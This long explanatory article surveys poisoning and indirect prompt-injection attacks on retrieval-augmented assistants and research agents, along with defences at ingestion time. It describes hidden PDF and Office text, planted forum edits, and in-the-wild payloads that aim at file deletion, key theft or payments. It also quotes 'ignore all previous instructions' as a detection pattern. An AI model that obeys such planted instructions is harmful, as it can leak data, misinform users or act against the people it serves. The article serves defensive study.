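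The published figures could understate the risk to a private company. Test questions are mostly about public facts, and a model that learned the right answer in training has some basis for doubting a false passage. But the model has probably never read anything about the filter company's cartridge, so if the retriever returns only the passage that says three years, the model has no other information to check it against.

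### User-written pages

Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which take a question, run many web searches and write a report with citations. An attacker doesn't need special access to reach these agents, because they often read pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription, through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses that the systems retrieved, and the systems repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a topic.

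The researchers then simulated an edit to one of those pages without changing the live web. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and, if the chosen page was among them, added about 13 words promoting something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. If the search didn't return the page, the attack failed.

| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fictitious item, when it did | Report named it, over all runs |
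|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two and the fairest measure of what an attacker could expect from one edit. Its values are well below the 90% found in the early laboratory work. The paper's abstract gives the share of reports affected as 38% to 51%, but those figures cover only the runs in which the search returned the altered page.

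The attack's success varied by topic. Once an agent had seen the altered page, it named a fictitious roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but a fictitious cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. On the two topics about dietary supplements, the altered page almost never appeared in the searches, so the attack had almost no effect.

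The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack on commercial systems because that would have meant posting false content on real sites, which they considered unethical, but they did count those systems' citations. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, which suggests that a forum comment is much more likely to influence Google's system than OpenAI's.

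A deep-research agent reads pages when someone asks a question, so its operator has no ingestion step at which to inspect them. But the filter company's crawler collects forum pages in advance and would store the same 13 words, so a comment that influences live agents could also end up in a knowledge base.

### Cases in deployed products

An uninspected document can cause a system to leak other documents. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers office workers' questions from their own email and files. Aim Security, the firm that found the flaw, reported in June 2025 that an outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the message and pass confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

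This was a demonstration. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. When the employee asked the question, the message was already in the mailbox that Copilot searches, so a filter could have held it back before then. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but Aim's message got past it.

A document can do harm even if nobody wrote it maliciously. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, told people to add glue to pizza sauce. Zhang and colleagues recount that the source was an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Google's search engine would have collected the page long before anyone asked AI Overviews about pizza.

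In 2026, after Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their study, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said people were already posting there to influence AI systems' answers, and they changed their moderation rules. Their reports show that people tried, but not that any AI system repeated the posted claims. The targets were probably assistants that search the web live.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers adapted 460 questions from such forums and simulated an attack that promoted a nonexistent compound. The altered text reached the agent in 99 runs, and the agent named the compound in 46 of them, or 10% of all the questions. That rate is much lower than those for restaurants or roadside assistance, but the people affected would have asked about a largely unapproved substance and received a report naming an invented one.

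### Instructions on live web pages

Security researchers have also searched for injected instructions that other people planted. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten that it had found on public websites, which Sewani describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Each is text meant for an AI system that reads the page.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes payloads with aims ranging from petty to serious. One told AI systems not to answer questions about the page, on the grounds that the copyright owner had forbidden it. Another told them to credit the content to a particular consultant and suggest hiring him. The more dangerous ones tried to delete files through a coding assistant, obtain a secret access key, or send $5,000 through PayPal.

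An injected instruction does not always come from an attacker. A site owner may consider the copyright notice a legitimate way to protect his work. If the filter company's crawler collected a dealer's page with such a notice, the assistant might refuse to discuss that dealer's products, and the company could spend a long time looking for a technical fault.

The harm an instruction can do depends on what the AI system is allowed to do. The filter company's assistant only answers questions, so it couldn't delete files or send $5,000, but it could still recommend the consultant. The same pages would pose a more serious risk if the assistant issued refunds.

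Forcepoint calls these "working attacks" in its promotional material. The evidence shows that somebody put the instructions on real pages, but not that they worked on anyone, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no victim. Forcepoint also sells security products, so it benefits if customers take the threat seriously. The pages still deserve some weight, because the payment instruction gave an exact amount and destination, which suggests that its author meant it to be used.

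Ten examples also can't show how common such pages are. Google published a report in the same week that drew on a much larger store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google focused on static sites, including blogs and forums, and excluded social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also examined prevalence that month. Such counts can show how many pages contain instructions for AI systems, but they don't measure harm, because a page that every AI system ignores counts the same as one that empties somebody's account.

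Nobody knows how often real attacks succeed. Measuring this would require knowing how many AI systems read each planted page and how many then did what the attacker wanted, and the companies that run those systems hold most of that information. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. A customer who is wrongly told that her water filter cartridge lasts three years has no reason to complain until something seems wrong with the water, and she may never connect the problem with a forum post.

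## Which problems can a scanner find in the file itself?

A scanner can find a problem without understanding the document if someone can state the problem as a rule. For example, software can test whether a file contains a program, whether its text is white on a white page, or whether the company already has the document. These checks cover malware, personal data, encoded strings, duplicates, invisible characters and hidden text. They can be fast and fairly accurate, but none of them tests whether a statement is true.

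### Malware, personal data and encoded strings

A malware scanner compares a file's code and structure with those of known malicious files, and typically blocks or quarantines a match. A related technique, content disarm and reconstruction, treats every file as suspect, so it rebuilds each one from the parts that conform to the format and strips out embedded objects. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) points out that these tools target malformed files and active content, so a valid document without code passes.

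Scanners for personal data compare the text with patterns, such as the layout of a bank account number, and often use a trained model to recognise names and addresses. In Amazon's design for redacting documents before ingestion, the software replaces each match with a label for its type, so a customer's name becomes "NAME". AWS's *Protect sensitive data in RAG applications with Amazon Bedrock* explains that using a row of asterisks instead would make retrieval less accurate, because many documents would contain the same string of symbols.

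That design handles only text, so an address in a photograph of a delivery label would go into the index unless the company added a step for images. Patterns also miss unfamiliar formats. AWS warns that the patterns in its sample guardrail don't cover every way of writing a date of birth. A pattern can also match something the assistant needs, such as the phone number of the company's repair line.

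People can disguise text or code by encoding it, for example in base64, which turns data into a long run of letters and digits. In its security blog post, AWS suggests looking for such strings with Amazon Comprehend, which estimates which language a document uses and gives a confidence score. Ordinary English should score high, and encoded strings should lower the score. If the score falls below a threshold such as 85%, the workflow sends the document to a language model for decoding and then to a classifier, and a person reviews whatever the classifier flags as suspicious.

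AWS gives no error rates for this check. One short encoded line in a ten-page manual might barely change the score. A harmless file in a language Comprehend doesn't support would score low, and a parts list made up mostly of serial numbers might too.

### Exact and near duplicates

To find exact duplicates, software computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that will almost certainly differ between two files unless they are identical. The system can skip a new file if its fingerprint matches one already in the index. With this check, the system would index only one of five identical copies of an old manual in the support folder. The check would miss a copy with one extra space, because the space would change the fingerprint.

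Near-duplicate detection measures overlap instead. One common method lists every three-word sequence in each document and divides the number of sequences that the two documents share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the filter company corrects a 3,000-word manual by changing "twelve months" to "six months". Each version has 2,998 sequences, and the edit changes three of them, so if no sequence repeats, the overlap is 2,995 / 3,001, or 99.8%. A filter that drops near duplicates of indexed documents would reject the corrected manual and leave the old one in the index. To prevent this, the company would need a rule for choosing between versions, such as keeping the one with the later approval date.

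Attackers who plant several texts for one question can avoid duplicate detection by wording each one differently. *CPA-RAG* (2025), which presents a poisoning attack, describes natural-sounding texts as more resistant to duplicate detection and to filters that look for statistically unusual wording.

### Hidden text in PDFs

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page, and the text an extractor recovers may not match what the page shows. People already exploit this mismatch to hide instructions for language models. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) collected 113 real documents with such instructions, including 65 CVs, almost all of which told the model to recommend the candidate.

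The simplest check looks for text with any of a list of suspicious properties, such as a tiny font or a position outside the page, and removes it. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways in which a PDF's extracted text can differ from its visible page, 11 of which use hidden text. In the paper's tests, OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in filters for hidden text, blocked three of those 11.

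The other 14 methods need no hidden text. A reader can see everything on the page, but the extractor returns different words or reorders them, so a filter for hidden text has nothing to remove. All seven commercial AI services that Liu and Ming tested through their APIs were vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25 methods, and one was vulnerable to 21.

Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for structures in the file that could cause a difference. It took less than 0.3 seconds per document on average. They ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, all presumed harmless. It found signs of hidden text in fewer than 0.5% of the files in each group, but it flagged the fonts in 6.8% of the academic papers. They inspected 30 of those font warnings and found no attacks. Most came from TeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists. They therefore recommend using the scanner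 to choose which files need a closer look, and advise against blocking files based on its warnings alone.

A scanner that runs after extraction has much less information to work with. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and tested detectors on 2,919 that they had kept out of training. PromptGuard, Meta's text classifier, received only the extracted words and caught 25% of the injected files. A hybrid detector that also used the PDF's structure caught 971 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4%).

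The 4% false-alarm rate is an average over harmless files, half of which were clean originals and half variants that the researchers matched to the injected files to make the test harder. The reported accuracy on the matched files implies that nearly all the false alarms came from these variants, at a rate of about 8%. A company whose harmless files have unusual structures might see a rate closer to 8%.

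The detector also did badly on some kinds of attack missing from its training data. When the hidden message was an acrostic, it gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim their results carry over to real documents, or to attackers who know how the detector works.

### One cell with two values

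Office files can also give a person and a language model different information. In Li's example, a cell in a budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000, but its number format divides the value by a thousand for display, so a person who opens the file in Excel sees $1,000. Most extractors ignore the format and return 1,000,000, which the language model then receives.

This difference between displayed and extracted values can cause trouble without an attacker, because Excel offers such formats for showing figures in thousands. Under the heading "thousands of dollars", a displayed 1,000 means $1 million. If the extractor returns that heading with the stored value of 1,000,000, the model may report $1 billion. If the sheet has no such heading, a manager may read a budget as $1,000 and approve it, while the assistant reports it as $1 million.

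Li tested ten widely used extractors by placing unique marker strings throughout Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and checking which strings each extractor returned. Li calls each place that can hold text a channel. In 19 channels, at least one extractor returned text that a person could not see in the normal view, such as speaker notes, hidden slides or hidden rows. In 12 others, at least one extractor dropped text that a person could see, such as footers, footnotes or text boxes. PowerPoint extractors mostly added invisible text, while Word extractors mostly lost visible text.

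Extractors can also change the meaning of text that they keep. Six of the seven extractors that read spreadsheets returned the stored 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000. Four of the five that read presentations put the text boxes on a test slide in the wrong order. This kind of error can turn "Contractor indemnifies Client" into "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses who has to pay.

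Checking that a file is valid doesn't reveal whether its extracted content matches what Office displays. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) describes 210 Office files built with such a mismatch. All 210 opened normally and passed Microsoft's validation software.

A scanner can't simply flag every file that contains one of these features, either. Li looked for them in 2,229 real files from government collections and open-data sites. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word documents, and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. In 7% of spreadsheets, a format materially changed a displayed value. A company that quarantined every file with one of these features would hold back most of its presentations.

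### From uploaded files to an index

Li built five attacks from these differences and tried each one ten times on each of eight products in October 2026. Four were chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four were coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Antigravity and GitHub Copilot CLI). An attack succeeded if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy, which happened in 64% of the 400 trials. The number-format attack succeeded most often, at 88%.

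The software that read the file seems to have mattered more than the model. Gemini's chat assistant failed every trial, while Antigravity, also from Google, failed 22% of them. Antigravity and Claude Code, the two products misled least often, unpacked the file and inspected its parts, which helped only when they checked the right detail. The number format misled Antigravity in one of ten trials and Claude Code in all ten.

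The 64% is an average over attacks that Li designed to succeed, using only a few documents, so it doesn't measure how often these products misread ordinary files. It also comes from files that users uploaded themselves and could open to check the answer. Most people who question a RAG assistant never open the source document, and a single misread file can mislead everyone who asks about it.

Li also ran an experiment closer to the conditions of a RAG system, where the model usually receives text from the index and has no file to unpack. Three models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) received only the extracted text and a question about the altered content. With text from markitdown, Microsoft's open-source extractor, every model gave the false reading in all ten trials of each of the four attacks tested. All three answered correctly when the text came from a clean version of the document.

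The experiment left out chunking and retrieval, either of which could help or hurt. As Liu and Ming note, chunking may split the altered passage, and the retriever may never select it. But neither step can restore text that the extractor dropped. Li's example is a pump manual with a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in the footer. If the extractor skips footers, the retriever can't find the limit whatever the user asks, and the assistant could describe the pump accurately without mentioning the limit.

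Builders can reduce these differences by cleaning the markup and characters, reading an image of the page, or working out from the file what a person would see.

### Cleaning markup and characters

Cleaning suits web pages because their markup often identifies hidden text. A sanitiser removes hidden or off-screen elements and risky attributes, and keeps the visible text. Unicode normalisation then deletes zero-width characters, which readers can't see, and replaces some unusual characters with their standard equivalents. The cleaned text goes on to chunking, so a match changes the document but doesn't delay it.

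Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested 6,200 pages in the style of social media. They placed instructions in five parts of the pages and counted how often open language models from 2024, such as Llama 3, followed them after retrieval.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Markup sanitised | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
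| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each method helps with the problem it targets and does almost nothing about the others. Sanitising cuts attacks through hidden elements by nearly two thirds, and normalising reduces attacks through zero-width characters. Neither has much effect on attacks through accessibility labels, the descriptions that software for blind users reads aloud.

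The last column overstates what cleaning can achieve, because "all defences" includes a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. That rule applies only when someone asks a question.

In a separate test on 2,350 real web pages, sanitising reduced the attack success rate from 22.7% to 12.0%. When the researchers adapted their attacks, the rate with sanitising rose to 15.8%. The two cleaning steps together also cut about 2 percentage points from the share of questions the system could answer. This may be because a sanitiser can remove useful text, such as an image description that explains a diagram of a filter housing.

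### Reading an image of the page

AWS calls its image-based filter a "format break". When someone uploads a document, a program converts it to PDF, for instance with the office software LibreOffice. Amazon Textract then renders each page as an image and applies optical character recognition (OCR). Another program saves the result as plain text in a separate folder, and the knowledge base reads only that folder. The conversion removes hidden text, macros, scripts and embedded objects.

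The method doesn't depend on knowing how someone hid the text, so it works against many tricks at once. But OCR software can read text that people would miss. Murray found that Tesseract, a popular OCR program, could read almost-white text on a white background, and had to blur low-contrast areas to prevent this. The format break also discards pictures, and AWS lists only six languages from which Textract extracts printed text, forms and tables.

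An Office file can look different depending on which program renders it. Li rendered the budget spreadsheet in LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and one of them misread the number format. Reading the values from that image would replace the extractor's error with the renderer's.

Rendering is also slow. On academic papers, Liu and Ming measured an average of more than 20 seconds per PDF for rendering and OCR. A provider may therefore render only short files, and Liu and Ming may have observed this in Gemini's chat assistant. None of their 25 methods worked on the assistant when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. The product gave the user no sign that anything had changed. A company that tested its pipeline only on short manuals could miss such a change.

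Murray's PhantomLint saves time by using OCR only on suspicious passages. It first compares the extracted text with a list of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". If a passage resembles one of them, PhantomLint renders that part of the page, reads it with OCR, and reports any suspicious words missing from the image. It still took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop.

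PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 of Murray's real documents. This was a fairly easy test, because Murray had found many of them by searching for phrases like those on the list. On 3,257 papers accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false (about 0.09% of the papers). The organisers had earlier reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the posted versions or PhantomLint missed them. A hidden sentence giving the wrong cartridge interval would probably pass, because it resembles nothing on the list and PhantomLint would never compare it with the page.

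### Rebuilding the visible text

Li's own defence, Prism, works out what an Office program would display without drawing the page. Most of the rules for this are in the format's specification, which is more than 5,000 pages long. Prism collects every piece of text in the file, removes what the normal view hides, applies the number formats, puts the pieces in order and joins them. It returns 1,000 for the budget cell, and its text of the pump manual includes the footer with the pressure limit.

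The specification leaves some questions open, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide. In such cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, has an AI model read each image, and compares the results. If the results agree, Prism uses the text in that order; otherwise, it flags the passage as ambiguous.

A company can use Prism in place of its extractor, so the index receives only the rebuilt text. It can also keep its extractor, use Prism to check the output, and treat a mismatch as a reason to quarantine the file.

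Prism recovered the correct reading in all five attacks. Li then created 28 more documents with different wording, values and hiding places, and Prism's rules recovered the visible text in every one. The three models from the earlier experiment gave the false answer in all 84 trials with ordinary extracted text and in none of the 84 with Prism's text. These results are encouraging, but the same researcher designed both the attacks and the defence. In a separate test, the rules missed text half a point high.

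The rules take about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. Rendering takes about 12 seconds, and Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations need it, so the average speed depends heavily on the type of file. If 1,000 files of one type were processed one after another, rendering would add about 8 minutes for spreadsheets, 42 minutes for Word documents and more than 3 hours for presentations.

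Prism flagged five (2.6%) of the 193 harmless files Li tested. With so few files, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The files came from a collection for testing Apache POI, a software library, and may be more unusual than a typical company's files. Several of the five contained a real difference, such as text outside the visible area of a slide. Li counted these as false alarms because nobody had meant any harm, but a company might want to know about them.

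Prism doesn't cover the older Office formats (DOC, XLS and PPT), encrypted files or images. Its fast rules also skip chart text and printed headers in spreadsheets, and they don't yet handle the contents of presentations. PDFs and web pages would need separate rules. The filter company could use Prism on a customer's Word file but not on the PDF of installation notes.

Using the displayed value can also cause mistakes. In a spreadsheet with figures in thousands, Prism would return the 1,000 that Excel displays for a budget of a million dollars. If chunking then separated the number from its heading, the assistant could report a budget of $1,000.

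### A false sentence in plain sight

Suppose the customer's installation notes state in ordinary black type that the cartridge lasts three years. Scanners for malware and personal data don't flag the claim. The language check gives the file a high score because it's in plain English, and the duplicate check finds no earlier copy. Sanitising and normalising don't change the sentence. OCR reads the same words that the extractor returned, and a version of Prism for PDFs would correctly classify them as visible.

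These checks compare the file only with a list of patterns, with other files, or with its own appearance, so they can't detect a false statement such as a wrong interval. An attacker who knows this has little reason to hide the false text. Mu and colleagues describe attackers who rephrase false text until its statistics closely match those of ordinary writing.

Instructions in visible text can also get through. Guo and Wei found that 49% of the attacks that still worked after their defences used visible commands in the body of the page. A sanitiser leaves visible text in place, so stopping these commands requires checking what the text means.

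## Can a scanner recognise malicious instructions or false claims?

To classify visible text, a scanner must rely on an assumption about how malicious documents differ from harmless ones. Developers have tried four methods, each based on a different assumption.

| Method | Assumption about a malicious document |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Its wording is unnatural |
| Trained classifier | It resembles the attacks in the classifier's training data |
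| Language model as judge | It shows warning signs that the model knows or that the prompt lists |
| Comparison across the collection | It is one of several very similar documents |

A malicious document that doesn't fit the assumption passes the check, and the check may flag a harmless one that does.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, *t₁* to *tₙ*, the formula is

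PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Garbled text scores higher than predictable text. A perplexity filter flags documents that score above a threshold. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) explains that a high score suggests poor quality and therefore a greater chance of poisoning. This reasoning makes sense for attacks that add strings of odd words to push a document up the retriever's ranking.

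A false sentence can still look ordinary, though. Suppose a model assigns the five words of the false sentence "The cartridge lasts three years" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The perplexity is 7.2. If "six" is twice as likely as "three", and "months" is as likely as "years", the true sentence "The cartridge lasts six months" scores 6.3. Random characters might score in the thousands, so any sensible threshold would let both sentences through.

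Attackers can also use language models to write their documents, which makes the text fluent. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) quote results from the original PoisonedRAG study as AUC values. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious text a higher score than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, which means the poisoned texts were usually more fluent than the harmless ones.

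*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for DEJA, a newer attack. Harmless passages from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 29.0, while the malicious ones averaged 12.2. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, the malicious documents were also more fluent than the harmless ones, and an ordinary perplexity filter missed all of them.

A company could reverse the filter and reject unusually fluent text, which would have worked better than chance in these tests. But *Beyond Explicit Refusals* points out that on the financial texts this would penalise the most reliable genuine passages. The filter company might reject its professionally edited manual first.

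Another variant compares the perplexity of two parts of the same document. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* proposes it on the grounds that poisoned texts are often uneven. The method measures the difference between the parts for a random sample of the knowledge base and flags a text whose difference is unusual for that sample. It might catch a PDF in which a string of keywords follows a page of normal prose, but it has little to detect if a single author or language model wrote the whole text. It could also flag a harmless manual that ends with a parts list.

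### Trained classifiers

Developers build a classifier by training a small language model on many examples of injected and harmless text so that it learns to tell them apart. PromptGuard, which Meta released in 2024, sorts text into harmless content, injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. DataSentinel (2025) trains its detector on injections repeatedly revised to evade it, so that it learns to recognise harder cases.

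Jin and colleagues ran PromptGuard and DataSentinel on stored documents, which is close to what a company would do at ingestion. They used six public collections and five attacks that gave the model explicit instructions, such as to ignore its earlier instructions and give a certain answer. PromptGuard missed almost none of the malicious documents, but it flagged 27.9% of harmless ones on average. DataSentinel flagged 0.4% of harmless documents, but it missed 19% to 70% of the malicious ones, depending on the attack.

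PromptGuard's false positive rate varies widely between collections. It flagged 0.3% of the scientific abstracts in SciFact and 57.5% of the Wikipedia passages in HotpotQA. A company therefore can't predict its own rate from the average, and would have to run the detector on a sample of its documents.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested PromptGuard 2, the successor to PromptGuard, and several other detectors on a benchmark of about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the texts were malicious.

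| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 8% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% (attacks of all kinds) | 82.4% |
| Fomin's own detector | 66.7% | 6.8% |

PromptGuard 2 raises very few false alarms, but it misses nearly two thirds of indirect injections. Meta may have accepted more missed attacks to get fewer false alarms, but the two tests behind these results are too different to prove it. Jin and colleagues used short, blunt instructions, while Fomin used more varied attacks, and his harmless texts were mostly prompts and emails.

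Fomin's detector is a probe, which examines the internal activity of an open language model as it processes a text. With a stricter threshold, it caught 53.1% of indirect injections and flagged 3.7% of harmless texts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, so he has an interest in showing that his approach beats existing products. He also reports the detector's weaknesses in detail, and these are probably more useful to a company than the ranking.

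Developers usually train a classifier on part of each dataset and test it on the rest. Tested this way, Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.996. When he left a whole dataset out of training and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. In his tests, a simple classifier could tell which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. A detector can therefore score well by learning which text formats tend to contain attacks, without learning much about the attacks themselves.

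One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others, but a probe trained without any of them flagged 17.4%. The filter company's situation is like the second case, because no vendor has trained a detector on its support folder. Results also depended heavily on the underlying model. With one model, Fomin's probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset he had left out of training, and with another it caught none.

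Some false alarms come from single words that also appear in injections. A manual may tell the reader to ignore a warning light or override a valve. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The rate rose from zero to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from zero to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so Granite's 10.6% is 12 prompts.

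Neither LLaDA-Guard, the model that the paper introduces, nor Google's ShieldGemma flagged any of the harmless prompts. This result doesn't measure detection, however, since a model that never flags anything would get the same perfect score. Guard models like these mostly check conversations for unsafe content. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested injection attacks on AI agents built on 19 language models, found that such classifiers transfer poorly to instructions in material the agents encounter while working.

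### A language model as judge

A company can also ask a general-purpose language model whether each document looks malicious. This needs no training data, and the company can change the criteria by editing the prompt.

*MIRAGE* (2025), which presents a poisoning attack, includes a prompt of this kind. The prompt tells a model to rank documents by how suspicious they look and lists signs of poisoning, including garbled text, awkward insertions, contradictions, odd formatting, unexpected commands and robotic language. It describes normal documents as having a consistent style and professional formatting.

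Several of these criteria favour well-written documents. A customer who types honest notes in a hurry, in her second language, could look more suspicious than a seller who uses a language model to write three polished paragraphs claiming that a cartridge lasts three years. Checking for unexpected commands is more useful, because a well-written document with an injected instruction would still contain one.

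The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Fomin tried four prompts with the same model on about 10,000 texts. The most lenient caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. The most suspicious, which told the model to act as a security analyst, caught 93% but flagged 18.9% of harmless texts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The best prompt he considered usable caught 46% of injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. A company that used a reasonable-looking prompt without testing it could get results anywhere in that range.

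Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as the judge, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better. His results still show that a vendor's figure for "an LLM judge" means little unless the vendor also discloses the prompt.

*CourtGuard* (2025) divides the judgment among several language-model agents. This generally raised fewer false alarms than using a single model but missed more injections. When both used Llama, the single model caught about four times as many of the malicious emails in one set. With Microsoft's Phi, the group of agents caught more. Adding agents seems to change the balance between the two errors without reliably reducing both.

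Unlike a small classifier, a judge has learned many facts, so it might flag a document that gives the wrong capital of France. But it won't have learned the replacement interval for the filter company's cartridge. Mohanty and colleagues note that CorruptRAG, the attack that plants a single false document per question, lost little of its effectiveness against detection by a language model. The judge also has to read the document, so an attacker can include an instruction telling the judge to approve it.

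### CleanBase

The methods so far examine each document separately. CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues published in May 2026, compares documents with one another. It relies on the fact that attackers often plant several documents for the same question, and these tend to be very similar because they must all match the question and support the same answer.

Suppose the filter company's knowledge base holds 1,000 documents, and a seller has posted the three-year claim on five forums in slightly different words. CleanBase works in three steps:

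1. It computes an embedding for every document and links each document to its *k* most similar neighbours, where *k* is normally 10. The five posts are among one another's closest neighbours, so all ten possible links between them exist. Each post also has links to less similar documents, such as the manual's page on cartridges.
2. It removes the weaker links. From a random half of the links, it calculates the mean similarity μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the similarities vary. It then keeps only the links above the threshold τ = μ + zσ, where *z* is normally 2.5. If the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. The posts have similarities of 0.90 to 0.96 with one another, so their ten links survive. Their links to the manual, at 0.78, do not.
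3. It looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all link to one another. The five posts form a clique, and CleanBase flags all five.

This procedure does not depend on what the posts claim. If five customers had posted the correct interval in similar words, CleanBase would flag them too. It would not flag nearly identical product pages from two dealers, because two pages are too few, but if a third dealer copied the description, it would flag all three. It would also flag five copies of an old manual, so a company should probably remove duplicates first.

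Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with PromptGuard and DataSentinel. They used the five attacks with explicit instructions and four designed for RAG. Two of the four were versions of PoisonedRAG, one for an attacker who knows which retriever the system uses and one for an attacker who doesn't. The other two were GASLITEing, in which the attacker plants passages that rank highly for a range of questions, and Phantom, in which the planted passages take effect when a chosen word appears in a question. The table gives averages over the six collections.

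| | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents flagged | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Explicit instructions missed (average of five attacks) | under 0.1% | 35.0% | 0.6% |
| PoisonedRAG missed, retriever unknown | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
| PoisonedRAG missed, retriever known | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |
| GASLITEing missed | 3.8% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Phantom missed | 29.4% | 99.2% | 16.5% |

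CleanBase has the best balance of errors in this test. DataSentinel almost never flags a harmless document, but it misses nearly all the documents from three of the four RAG attacks because those attacks don't need an obvious instruction. Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong, who co-wrote CleanBase, also helped develop DataSentinel, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

PromptGuard seems to do fairly well against PoisonedRAG partly because it flags so many documents, including harmless ones. When the attacker didn't know the retriever, PromptGuard missed only 3.8% of the PoisonedRAG documents in Natural Questions, but it also flagged 35.9% of the harmless ones. In ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it flagged 6.2% of harmless documents and missed 99.8% of the poisoned ones.

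CleanBase's results also vary by dataset. When the PoisonedRAG attacker knew the retriever, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the malicious documents in Natural Questions but only 0.2% in ArguAna. Its false positive rate ranged from about 0.1% in SciFact to 4% in HotpotQA.

CleanBase's accuracy also depends on its settings. Without the second step, it flagged 99.5% of the harmless documents in Natural Questions, because nearly every document belongs to some group of loosely related ones. When the researchers switched to another common embedding model, ANCE, the share of PoisonedRAG documents that CleanBase missed in Natural Questions rose from 9.6% to 92.6%. The false positive rate stayed low, so a company that made the same switch would not have noticed the problem unless it had planted test documents of its own. Raising *k* catches more malicious documents but also flags more harmless ones, and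 raising *z* has the opposite effect.

Jin and colleagues also derive upper limits for both error rates. One part of the limit on false positives is the chance that some of a harmless document's neighbours are linked to each other:

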